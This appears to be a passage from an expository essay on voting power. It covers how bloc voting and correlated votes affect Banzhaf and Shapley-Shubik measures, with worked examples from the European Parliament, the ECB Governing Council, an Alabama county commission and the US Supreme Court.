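| 50% (separate voting) | 0.273 | 0.273 |

When members vote against their bloc one time in five, the two loners are almost equally powerful. At a rate of one in ten, a bloc still looks disciplined to an outsider, because any two of its members agree in 82 per cent of votes.

*Bridging Dependence* (2026) uses a model of the same form, in which each voter copies an opinion leader with a fixed probability and otherwise decides alone. If a voter deciding alone is equally likely to vote either way, one who copies the leader 80 per cent of the time votes against the leader 10 per cent of the time.

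The loner's power depends on when members rebel as well as how often. A party that lets its members rebel only when the result is safe can have many rebels and still leave the loner powerless. If members rebel mostly on close votes, the loner may be critical more often than in the table.

A dummy created by the voting rule itself, rather than by bloc voting, remains a dummy even when votes are correlated. Kaniovski (2007), in *The Exact Bias of the Banzhaf Measure of Power*, takes the game $[6; 4,2,2,1]$ and lets the four players' votes be correlated, most strongly among the smaller ones. The largest player's chance of being critical falls from 0.75 to 0.70 and that of each middle player from 0.25 to 0.225. The smallest player's chance stays at zero, because correlation changes how often each coalition occurs but not which coalitions win. Luxembourg was powerless in this way in the old Council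 of Ministers, because no government could split its votes. If the same weights instead stand for nine people in blocs, and each breaks ranks one time in ten, the member who votes alone is critical with probability 0.135.

### Voters with known leanings

The analysis so far assumes that each bloc is as likely to vote yes as no. Gelman also asks who gains from an agreement when the members know one another's leanings. He assumes that votes are independent once the leanings are known, and that the margin among everyone else is about equally likely to take any value in the range that matters. Under these assumptions, a voter's influence is proportional to the number of votes they can expect to control.

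Nobody gains from joining a pair, whatever the leanings, just as under random voting. In a bloc of three, a member controls three votes when the other two disagree and none when they agree, compared with one vote when voting alone. Voter 1 therefore gains if the other two disagree more than a third of the time:

$$p_2(1-p_3) + p_3(1-p_2) > \tfrac13,$$

where $p_2$ and $p_3$ are their chances of voting yes. If all three chances lie between 0.21 and 0.79, all three voters gain. That is a wide range, and voters outside it can sometimes gain too.

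| Chances of voting yes | Votes each can expect to control in the bloc |
|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 |
| 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 1.5, 2.46, 1.5 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.54, 0.54, 0.54 |

Two voters who oppose each other and a third who wavers all gain influence by forming a bloc. Three like-minded voters lose almost half of their influence, because the other two members usually agree and so decide the bloc's vote without the third. Larger blocs must be more evenly balanced between yes and no for their members to gain. Eleven voters with the same probability of voting yes gain only if that probability is between about 0.29 and 0.71.

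Influence is different from getting one's way, so this doesn't necessarily mean that parties should recruit their enemies. Gelman notes that his results can change if voters care about getting their way. When the three voters who lean 90 per cent towards yes vote separately, their votes favour what any one of them wants by an average margin of 2.28. When they unite, the margin rises to 2.46. They win slightly more often as a bloc, though each has less say in what the bloc does. Like-minded people therefore have a reason to unite that Banzhaf measures don't capture.

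### The evidence against random voting

The most sustained criticism of the random voting assumption concerns elections. If a million people voted at random, the difference between the two sides' vote shares would have a standard deviation of a tenth of a percentage point, but large elections are seldom that close.

Gelman and colleagues rejected random voting because of how the margin changes with the size of the electorate. They took the votes for President in each state from 1960 to 2000 and fitted a curve $c\,n^{\alpha}$ to the distance between a party's share and one half, where $n$ is the number of voters. Random voting implies $\alpha = -0.5$, but the best fit was $-0.16$. They did the same for both houses of Congress, both chambers of state legislatures, and European national elections from 1950 to 1998. In every case $\alpha$ was closer to 0 than to $-0.5$, and about $-0.1$ fits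 the data overall.

They attribute this to swings of opinion. A recession or a scandal moves many voters in the same direction, so a large electorate does not behave like many independent coin tosses. To check, they shifted the vote shares in each year's congressional districts so that the national vote was even, then shuffled the districts at random among the states. This removed the national, regional and state swings, and $\alpha$ became $-0.494$, almost exactly the value expected under random voting.

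Members of large blocs therefore lose most of their advantage. California had 38 times as many voters as Vermont in 2000. If a state's power is proportional to its number of voters, a Californian has about $\sqrt{38}$, or 6.2, times the power of a Vermonter under random voting. With $\alpha = -0.1$, the ratio is $38^{0.1}$, or 1.4.

These are mass electorates, and committees might differ. Gelman keeps random voting as a default for legislatures, especially on issues where members make temporary deals. But small bodies don't vote independently either. In *Theorems for Exchangeable Binary Random Variables with Applications to Voting Theory*, Kaniovski presents votes of the United States Supreme Court, whose nine justices have one vote each, and concludes that the evidence "overwhelmingly refutes" independence.

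The bloc game removes part of this difficulty by treating members who vote together as one player, but it still assumes that the blocs vote independently of each other. On the board with blocs of 4, 3 and 2, the bloc of two is critical when the other two disagree, which happens half of the time if they vote at random. Even if the members of each bloc always vote together, the bloc of two decides 90 per cent of votes when the other two are rivals who disagree on nine proposals in ten, and only 10 per cent when they are allies who agree on nine in ten.

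### How large the error is

Kaniovski calculates how far the Banzhaf measure misstates a voter's chance of being critical when the other votes are correlated. One voter is independent. The others each say yes with probability one half, and the correlation between any two of them is $c$, where 0 means no tendency to agree and 1 means that they always do. Correlations between pairs don't determine how often larger groups agree, so he chooses the distribution closest to random voting. For simple majority and an odd number $n$ of voters, he finds

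$$\text{chance of being critical} = \text{Banzhaf measure} \times \left(1 - \frac{c\,(n-1)}{2}\right).$$

For an even number of voters, $n-2$ replaces $n-1$. On the nine-member board, a correlation of only 0.1 reduces the chance from 0.273 to 0.164, so the Banzhaf measure is too high by two thirds. The error grows with the size of the body. For nine voters, the formula gives zero at $c = 0.25$ and negative probabilities at higher correlations, where it no longer applies.

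Kaniovski concludes that positive correlation is likely to reduce an independent voter's power, but blocs can increase it. When the other eight members form two disciplined blocs of four, the loner's chance of casting the deciding vote rises from 0.273 to 0.5, even though votes within each bloc are perfectly correlated and no pair is negatively correlated. The formula spreads the correlation evenly over all pairs, which makes lopsided votes more common, whereas two equal blocs concentrate it within each bloc, which makes ties more common. Knowing only that members tend to agree is therefore not enough to tell whether a loner has gained or lost power.

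*Measuring voting power in games with correlated votes using Bahadur's parametrisation* (Kaniovski and Das, 2015) reports simulations of every voting game with up to six players. Both the Banzhaf measure and the Shapley-Shubik index tend to overstate power when votes are positively correlated, but the Shapley-Shubik index is usually closer to the true chance of being critical. This fits Straffin's derivation of that index, which assumes that voters' opinions move together.

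More recent work tries to estimate the correlations. Ballesteros, Mena and colleagues (2025), in *Reconstruction of the Probability Measure and the Coupling Parameters*, use a model of magnets from physics in which each group has a parameter for how strongly its members' votes align. At zero they vote independently, and higher values make lopsided votes within the group more likely. The paper shows how to estimate this parameter from voting records and use it to set the weight of each group's representative on a council. To keep the council's decisions as close as possible to the popular vote, each weight should equal the expected margin of the vote within the group. For a group of three, this is 1.5 if members vote independently, 2.46 if each independently departs from a common position one time in ten, and 3 if they always agree.

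Of two groups of equal size, the more cohesive one therefore deserves the larger weight. This is reasonable if the group's members agree by conviction. But if they vote alike under pressure, the larger weight benefits whoever applies the pressure, since the parameter is the same in both cases. Like the bloc game, the model also assumes that different groups vote independently.

Pitz and Ferraz (2026), in *Cohesion-Sensitive Power Indices*, give more weight to alliances between blocs that are close on a left-right scale, instead of treating all alliances as equally plausible. In the West German parliament elected in 1980, any two of the three parliamentary groups had a majority, so each had a Shapley-Shubik index of 1/3. When the liberal FDP moved to the right in 1982, the Social Democrats' adjusted index fell from 0.285 to 0.218, although each group's seats stayed the same. The direction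 of the change is convincing, but its size depends on a formula for closeness that Pitz and Ferraz chose rather than estimated from votes. The method also treats each group as a single player, so it doesn't account for members who vote against their group.

### Rules, abilities and observed blocs

Defenders of the standard measures, such as Felsenthal and Machover, reply to this evidence that the measures describe voting rules, not behaviour. Leech, whom Gelman and colleagues quote, appeals to "voter sovereignty". On this view, every member has the right to vote either way, so every combination of votes should count once.

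Gelman and colleagues reply that treating all voters equally doesn't require treating all combinations of votes equally, since a model in which opinions swing together can also treat every voter alike. They agree that a constitution should ignore passing political patterns. For example, nobody proposes giving Utah extra electoral votes because it is far from the national median. But they see no reason to ignore a pattern that appears in every electoral system they examined.

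Kirsch offers another defence, which treats the proposals, rather than the voters, as random. If a proposal and its exact opposite are equally likely to come up, a consistent voter says yes half of the time. This justifies the probability of one half but, as Kirsch points out, it doesn't make the voters independent. Two members with identical opinions would say yes to the same half of the proposals.

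Another defence of the measures treats power as an ability, which people have whether or not they use it. Grimmett suggests that absolute influence suits this idea, if we imagine one person exercising free will while everyone else votes as the model predicts. But how much a person can do still depends on what the others do. *Power and Freedom in Mechanisms* (2025) measures power by the number of outcomes a person can bring about. In a yes-or-no vote, that number is two if the person is critical and one otherwise, so its expected value is 1 plus the probability of being critical. Calculating this value still requires the same assumptions about other people's votes.

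Both defences are hard to use for someone who found the blocs by watching how members vote. The nine-member board's rule doesn't mention blocs, and under the rule alone every member has a power of 0.273. The loner's power falls to zero when we add the fact that the other eight vote in groups of three, three and two. Someone who used the voting record to establish that fact can't dismiss the rest of the record as irrelevant when it shows that two of the blocs are allies, or that members don't always vote with their bloc.

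The appeal to ability further weakens the case for the bloc game, because members can vote against their bloc, however they usually vote. If abilities count, we have to include this one, and the loner is then no longer a dummy.

There are two ways to keep the rule-based defence. The first applies when a rule or an enforceable contract creates the blocs, as when a state must cast all its electoral votes for one candidate, because the bloc game is then the voting rule. Otherwise, one can claim only that each group would have this power if these groups bound themselves to vote together. This conditional claim is a sound basis for judging a proposed alliance and needs no evidence that the groups vote together now.

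The Banzhaf measure doesn't support the claim that a particular member of an existing board has no influence. Kaniovski accepts the measure for judging rules when a body is being designed, but says it can't forecast how often a voter will be decisive afterwards. With a voting record, one can count how often the other eight members split four to four. This count requires no assumption about blocs, although in a short record it may rest on only a few votes.

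## Blocs in real equal-vote bodies

Applying the bloc game to a real body requires its membership, its quota and some evidence of who votes with whom. The European Parliament publishes thousands of roll-call votes, while the Governing Council of the European Central Bank publishes none. Local boards usually vote in public, but researchers have rarely studied how their votes divide by race or sex.

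### Countries or parties in the European Parliament

The European Parliament has 720 members with one vote each. They come from 27 countries, and all but a few dozen sit in one of eight political groups that cross national lines. The groups go back to 1953, when the Common Assembly, the Parliament's forerunner, let its members organise by politics instead of nationality. Bardi and Cellini (2024), in *Interparty Relations in the European Parliament 1952–2024*, call this a first in the history of international assemblies.

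A majority of all members is 361 votes. Some decisions need two thirds, or 480 votes, and many others need only a majority of those voting.

In the 1990s, political scientists studied the Parliament both ways. *The EU Parliament* (1995) found that the states' power matched their populations better in the Parliament than in the Council. *Voting Strength in the European Parliament* (Hosli 1997) used the Banzhaf index and found that national blocs would have power roughly in proportion to their seats, much like the state delegations in Luther Martin's House.

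Since members tended to vote by party, Hosli also calculated the power of the political groups. When a proposal needed an absolute majority, the two largest groups, the Socialists and the European People's Party (EPP), had a smaller share of power than of seats. When it needed two thirds, they had considerable power, and the Liberals and the small groups had almost none. Raunio and Wiberg (2002) found that no group ever controlled the outcome alone between 1979 and 2000, but every group had at least some power.

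National blocs in the European Parliament would still have power close to their share of seats. *Size of political groups in the European Parliament* (2024), from the Parliament's research service (EPRS), lists 96 seats for Germany, the most, and six each for Cyprus, Luxembourg and Malta, the fewest. With a quota of 361, Germany's bloc would have a Banzhaf measure of about 0.44 and Malta's about 0.025. Germany would have about 14 per cent of the power with 13 per cent of the seats.

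The table treats each political group in the European Parliament as a single player, weighted by the seats the Parliament lists for it at the start of the term in 2024. The 33 members who belong to no group count as separate voters. The last column assumes that each group decides its vote by majority and breaks ties by coin toss.

| Group | Seats | Share of seats | Banzhaf measure | Banzhaf index | Influence of each member |
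|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European People's Party (EPP), centre-right | 188 | 26.1% | 0.606 | 29.0% | 0.035 |
| Socialists and Democrats (S&D) | 136 | 18.9% | 0.362 | 17.3% | 0.025 |
| Patriots for Europe (PfE), far right | 84 | 11.7% | 0.249 | 11.9% | 0.022 |
| European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR) | 78 | 10.8% | 0.206 | 9.9% | 0.019 |
| Renew Europe, liberal | 77 | 10.7% | 0.201 | 9.6% | 0.018 |
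| Greens/European Free Alliance | 53 | 7.4% | 0.143 | 6.9% | 0.016 |
| The Left | 46 | 6.4% | 0.095 | 4.6% | 0.011 |
| Europe of Sovereign Nations (ESN), far right | 25 | 3.5% | 0.063 | 3.0% | 0.010 |
| Members without a group, together | 33 | 4.6% | | 7.7% | 0.005 |

No group's share of power differs from its share of seats by more than three percentage points. Bloc voting has a much larger effect on the influence of individual members. If all 720 members voted separately, each would have an influence of 0.030. In the party-group game, only EPP members have more influence than that, and a member without a group has a sixth as much.

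Hosli's finding about the two-thirds quota no longer holds. When a proposal needs two thirds, a group with more than a third of the seats has a veto. By Bardi and Cellini's figures, the EPP and the Socialists each held about 35 per cent at their peaks, but no group is that large today. At the two-thirds quota of 480, the EPP's measure falls to 0.40, but Renew's is still 0.16 and even the ESN's is 0.07.

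### Which division fits the votes

Rosalino, Curado and Pinheiro (2025), in *Multi-polarization during the 9th European Parliament*, tested both divisions on the 2019–2024 term. They used the votes of 695 members on 1,890 bills, leaving out nearly unanimous ones. They linked two members if both had supported the same bills more often than expected by chance, given how often each member voted yes and how popular each bill was.

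They then calculated the *modularity* of the network, which measures how much more often links fall inside given categories than they would if members formed links at random. The best division their algorithm found had a modularity of 0.520. Dividing members by political group gave 0.406, and dividing them by nationality gave only 0.041. Political groups, unlike countries, are therefore a good first approximation to the Parliament's blocs.

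Economic and monetary policy was an exception, with nationality scoring 0.549, slightly more than political group at 0.484. Rosalino and colleagues judged the 31 bills in this area too few to analyse further. Nearly all the links on these bills joined members of the same group, and most also joined members from the same country, so the blocs may have been national parties within the groups. Hix and Noury (2024), in *The 2024 European Parliament Elections*, also found that national positions mattered more than party ones across 35 votes from a special committee on artificial intelligence.

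### How well the political groups hold together

Researchers measure the *cohesion* of a group by how closely its members agree in roll calls, which are votes recorded by name. Hix, Noury and Roland used the *Agreement Index*. If $Y$, $N$ and $A$ are the numbers of a group's members who vote yes, vote no and abstain, and $M$ is the largest of the three, then

$$\text{Agreement Index} = \frac{M - \tfrac12\,(Y + N + A - M)}{Y + N + A}.$$

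The index is 1 when all members vote the same way and 0 when they split equally three ways. A group that splits 90 to 10 scores 0.85. An even split between yes and no still scores 0.25, so a deeply divided group can have a middling score. Hix, Noury and Roland found that the groups' cohesion rose over the Parliament's first five elected terms, up to 2004, even though enlargement had made its membership more diverse.

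For the term from 2019 to 2024, Hix and Noury used *Krippendorff's alpha*, which allows for agreement by chance. It compares how often pairs of members disagree with how often they would disagree if they voted at random:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{\text{observed disagreement}}{\text{disagreement expected by chance}}.$$

Alpha can be translated into a rate of defection. Suppose that nobody abstains and that members break ranks as in the earlier example of the nine-member board, each independently with probability $\varepsilon$. Two members then disagree with probability $2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$, compared with one half by chance. Hence

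$$\alpha = 1 - 4\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon) = (1 - 2\varepsilon)^2.$$

| Group, 2019–24 | Alpha | Implied chance that a member breaks ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Greens/European Free Alliance | 0.916 | 2% |
| S&D | 0.819 | 5% |
| EPP | 0.753 | 7% |
| Renew | 0.728 | 7% |
| The Left | 0.711 | 8% |
| ECR | 0.600 | 11% |
| Identity and Democracy (ID), far right | 0.500 | 15% |

In this model, a change in a group's position moves $b(1-2\varepsilon)$ votes on average, or $b\sqrt{\alpha}$, where $b$ is the number of members in the group. If the EPP is as cohesive now as it was then, its 188 seats count for about 163 votes. The Patriots for Europe replaced Identity and Democracy in 2024. If they were as cohesive as Identity and Democracy was, their 84 seats would count for about 59 votes.

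These averages hide large differences between subjects. Renew's alpha was 0.83 on industry and energy but 0.45 on the environment. Hix and Noury describe the centre-left majorities that depended on Renew in environmental votes as unstable. A group can therefore act as a single player on one subject and as several on another.

In *Analysing political dynamics in the new European Parliament*, Papakostas, Blavoukos and Matsoukas (2026) studied 221 roll calls from the first year of the current term. They measured how much each national party's votes differed from its group's. S&D was the most cohesive group, with the EPP and Renew close behind, and the ECR and the Patriots were the least cohesive. On Russia, for example, the Greek party Elliniki Lisi voted more like the ESN than like its own group, the ECR.

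Rosalino and colleagues found less unity in the centre. In their networks, the Greens and The Left each mostly stayed in a single cluster, while the EPP, S&D and Renew often split into several. Their method may exaggerate these splits because it counts abstentions and absences as failures to support a bill, so a member who often misses votes can look like a rebel.

The choice of votes also affects the results. Until 2009, most roll calls took place because a group asked for one, often on a contentious issue. The Parliament then made roll calls compulsory for final votes on legislation. Papakostas and colleagues cite research by Yordanova and Mühlböck showing that the older samples made the groups look less cohesive than they were.

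At least part of this cohesion comes from discipline. Hix and Noury report that the groups appoint whips, issue voting instructions and monitor how their members vote. The groups also give loyal members the important committee posts and demote rebels. This fits the two-stage model better than a model of shared preferences. But members may also face pressure from their national parties. Papakostas and colleagues count 203 national parties in the Parliament, 83 of them with a single member, and national parties often put their own priorities ahead of the group's.

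### Three camps with equal power

Even if each political group votes as one, the groups do not vote independently of each other, although the measures in the party-group game assume that they do. Hix and Noury found that in the 2019 to 2024 term, the majorities of Renew and S&D voted the same way 87 per cent of the time, and those of the EPP and S&D 73 per cent.

If allied groups always voted together, there would be three camps. S&D, Renew, the Greens and The Left have 312 seats in total, the EPP has 188, and the three groups to its right have 187. Any two camps would have a majority, but none would have one alone, even with all 33 members who belong to no group. Each camp would therefore have a Banzhaf measure of 1/2, although the first has 125 more seats than the third.

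A camp decides the outcome when the other two disagree, so agreement rates roughly indicate how often each camp would decide it. In the table, S&D represents the first camp, and Identity and Democracy or the Patriots represent the third.

| Camp | Under random voting | With 2019–24 agreement rates | With 2024–25 distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPP | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| S&D, Renew, Greens and The Left | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
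| ECR, Patriots and ESN | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.06 |

The last column comes from the distances that Papakostas and colleagues calculated between groups. They give each group a position between −1 and 1 on each vote, equal to its share of yes votes minus its share of no votes, and measure the distance between two groups over all the votes on a scale from 0 to 10. If both groups always vote as blocs, a distance of $d$ means that they disagreed in a fraction $(d/10)^2$ of the votes. S&D and the Patriots were 5.65 apart, which corresponds to disagreement in 32 per cent of the votes, while S&D and the EPP were 2.40 apart, which corresponds to 6 per cent.

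Papakostas and colleagues treat an absence as halfway between yes and no, which lowers the distances, so the figures in the last column are probably too low. Both sets of votes still rank the camps in the same order. The EPP is most often in a position to decide the outcome, and the right is least often in that position because the other two camps seldom disagree.

The groups to the right of the EPP can still matter a great deal in the European Parliament. In November 2025, the EPP passed a law cutting companies' sustainability obligations with support from the ECR, the Patriots and the ESN. CEPS (2026), a Brussels research institute, compares the Parliament to one with a minority government. The EPP relies on the centre for fundamental votes such as the budget, but can also draw on other majorities.

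The EPP's advantage depends on which disagreement divides the Parliament. On a left-right scale, the groups to its left have 312 seats and those to its right have 187, so any majority of neighbouring groups must include it. But Papakostas and colleagues found that the groups' votes followed their positions on European integration (correlation 0.82) more closely than their left-right positions (0.56). When the groups are ordered by support for integration, S&D and the EPP come first with 324 seats, and Renew completes a majority. Small changes in the expert ratings could alter this second ordering, because they put the EPP, Renew and the Greens within about a fifth of a point of one another on a ten-point scale.

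Abstentions are a further complication, because the standard bloc game requires every group to vote yes or no. EUmatrix, a service that tracks the Parliament's votes, describes a resolution on the European Ombudsman that failed by 250 votes to 233, with 76 abstentions. S&D, Renew, the Greens and The Left voted against it, the EPP and the Patriots voted for it, and most of the ECR and the ESN abstained. Just over a third of the Parliament's members were enough to defeat it, and the groups that abstained could have reversed the result by voting for it.

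The first camp had 312 members and the right had 187, but either could give the EPP a majority. In the bloc game, the three camps are equally powerful if the political groups vote independently. The voting record supports treating the groups as players, but it contradicts the assumption of independence and the conclusion that depends on it.

### The Governing Council of the European Central Bank

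The Governing Council of the European Central Bank (ECB) sets interest rates for the countries that use the euro. Its 27 members are the six members of the bank's Executive Board and the governors of 21 national central banks. The ECB's *Rotation of voting rights in the Governing Council* (2014), updated when Bulgaria joined the euro on 1 January 2026, explains that only 21 of the 27 have a vote in any month.

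| Members | Number | Votes between them | Share of months in which each can vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Board | 6 | 6 | 100% |
| Governors from Germany, France, Italy, Spain and the Netherlands | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| Other governors | 16 | 11 | 69% |

The ranking of countries depends on the size of their economies and financial sectors. All members may attend and speak, and each voting member has one vote. Interest rate decisions require a simple majority, so a proposal needs eleven votes to pass if every voting member votes.

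The sixteen governors from the smaller countries have eleven votes. If they always voted together, the game would be $[11; 11, 6, 4]$ and their bloc would be a dictator. The Executive Board and the governors from the five largest countries would have no power, since they have only ten votes between them.

Rotation has reduced this majority but not removed it. Until Lithuania joined the euro in 2015, all eighteen governors and six Board members could vote, according to OFCE, a French economic research centre. The thirteen governors from outside the five largest countries then had 13 of the 24 votes, also the smallest possible majority. If all 27 members could vote today, the governors from smaller countries would have sixteen votes, and their bloc could lose two of them and still have the fourteen needed for a majority. Under rotation, the bloc would lose its majority if one governor defected.

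The Executive Board is a more plausible bloc, because its members work together every day and do not represent national central banks. If it voted as one and the fifteen governors with a vote that month voted separately, the game would be $[11; 6, 1, \dots, 1]$. With 6 of the 21 votes, the Board would be critical whenever between five and ten governors voted yes, which has probability 28,886/32,768, or about 0.88.

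| | Everyone votes separately | Executive Board votes as one |
|---|---|---|
| Each member of the Board | 0.176 | 0.275 |
| A governor who has a vote that month | 0.176 | 0.061 |
| A governor from one of the five largest countries, averaged over the rotation | 0.141 | 0.049 |
| Any other governor, averaged over the rotation | 0.121 | 0.042 |

The second column assumes the Board decides by majority and tosses a coin to break ties. A bloc of this kind would reduce each governor's influence by nearly two thirds, whereas rotation makes a difference of only about a seventh between large and small countries.

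Grouping members by nationality would change much less. In practice, a country can have at most two votes, its governor's and that of a national on the Board. France, for example, has its governor and the bank's president, Christine Lagarde. If the other members voted separately, neither of the two would gain or lose influence by forming a bloc, as is true of any two equal voters.

National interests could still affect the votes without creating blocs of this kind, because governors from countries with similar economies may want the same interest rate. *European Monetary Policy and the ECB Rotation Model* compares the voting power of two such groups, the core of the euro area and its periphery. It replaces random voting with a calculation in which each governor's chance of voting yes depends on the interest rate the governor prefers. It also accounts for the president's power to set the Council's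 agenda, and analyzes each decision separately instead of averaging over many months.

This is a better model of the Council than random voting if the preferred interest rates are right. But governors who want the same rate are not necessarily a bloc.

CIDOB (2024), a research centre in Barcelona, discusses studies that tested whether members follow national objectives. Models that assumed they do, and that they bargain over interest rates with weights based on their countries' GDP, performed better than the alternatives. CIDOB does not consider the case for national voting clear-cut. If those models are right, the bloc game has a further problem, because a governor's weight in the bargaining would depend on the country's GDP rather than on having one vote.

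Direct evidence of blocs is missing because the Council does not publish its members' individual votes. The ECB publishes an account of each monetary policy meeting before the next one, but the account doesn't show who voted with whom. The bank also says the Council takes most decisions by consensus. Such agreement is weak evidence of blocs, since members may compromise before a vote. The possibility of a vote could still affect which compromise they reach.

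The United States Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee has twelve voting members, seven of whom sit on the Board of Governors. If those seven always voted together, their bloc would be a dictator and the five regional bank presidents would be dummies. The votes are public, and the seven do not always agree. In July 2025, governors Michelle Bowman and Christopher Waller voted against holding interest rates steady.

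In the bloc game for the European Central Bank's 27 members, the governors from the smaller countries together have a majority with no votes to spare, and a united Executive Board could decide most questions with its six votes. There is no published evidence that the governors from the smaller countries vote as a bloc, and too little to tell how often the Executive Board does.

### Race and sex on boards and courts

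The Rock County board in Wisconsin is a well-known example of blocs based on members' home cities. No one appears to have published a power index for blocs based on race or sex on a real board or court, so the figures below are hypothetical, although the memberships and votes are real.

The phrase "racial bloc voting" is common in American law, but it usually refers to the citizens who elect a board, not to the board's members. Citizens vote in secret, so experts infer how each racial group voted by comparing election results across precincts with different racial makeups. Even strong evidence of this kind doesn't establish how the winners vote once they take their seats, which requires the board's own voting record.

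The commission of Etowah County, Alabama, had six members in 1987. Four had served before a court settlement changed how the county elected its commissioners, and two were new. One of the new members, Lawrence Presley, was Black, and the other five commissioners were white. According to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Presley v. Etowah County Commission* (1992), the commission voted four to two to leave control of the county's roads with the four continuing members, with both new members voting against.

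When all six members vote, a proposal needs four votes to pass. If they vote separately, each has a Banzhaf measure of 10/32, or 0.31. The table compares this with three possible divisions into blocs.

| Division of the commission | Game | Presley's power |
|---|---|---|
| No blocs | $[4; 1,1,1,1,1,1]$ | 0.31 |
| By race | $[4; 5,1]$ | 0 |
| Four older members, with the new members separate | $[4; 4,1,1]$ | 0 |
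| White members in blocs of three and two | $[4; 3,2,1]$ | 0.25 |

Presley has no power in either of the middle rows, but for different reasons. A division by race would put the other new member, who was white, in the bloc that controls the commission. But that member voted with Presley, so the five white commissioners were not a bloc on this question. The vote fits the division between old and new members, who had opposite interests in who controlled the roads. One vote can rule out a bloc whose members must always agree, but it can't show that the four old members would stay together on other questions.

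The last row shows that being the only member of a minority does not by itself make someone powerless. If the five white members had formed blocs of three and two, Presley would have had as much power as the bloc of two.

Presley argued that the change needed federal approval under the Voting Rights Act. The Court disagreed because the change concerned the distribution of power among officials, not voting. It did not decide how much influence Presley had. Still, the case illustrates how a member can keep an equal vote but lose nearly everything it was supposed to decide.

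Inferring blocs from a few votes can be misleading, as the Supreme Court shows. After Ketanji Brown Jackson joined in June 2022, the Court had five men and four women. Five votes decide a case when all nine justices take part, so if the men and the women each voted as a bloc, the game would be $[5; 5,4]$ and the men would decide every case.

The Court has sometimes, but not always, divided by sex. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the five men outvoted the four women, and they did so again on the main question in *San Francisco v. EPA* (2025). But in the 2023 case on race in admissions at the University of North Carolina, Amy Coney Barrett joined the five men, and the other three women dissented. The Court's two Black justices, Jackson and Clarence Thomas, were on opposite sides in that case.

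Grouping the justices by the party of the President who appointed them gives $[5; 6,3]$ and explains the North Carolina vote, but not the two environmental cases, in which Barrett, a Republican appointee, voted with the three Democratic appointees. The other five Republican appointees still had a majority. A bloc of six on a court of nine can lose any one member and still win, so it can keep its power without perfect discipline.

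Barrett's power depends heavily on how the justices are divided. She is in a powerless bloc of four if they vote by sex, but in a bloc of six that decides every case if they vote by appointing party. If those six decided by majority and tossed a coin to break ties, her own influence would be 0.31, compared with 0.27 if all nine justices voted separately.

In each of these bodies, treating blocs as single players implies that some members would have no power despite having an equal vote. On the Etowah commission, one recorded vote supports this claim, but only for a single question about roads. On the Supreme Court, the record contradicts any claim that the women are powerless as a group, because they do not vote as a bloc.
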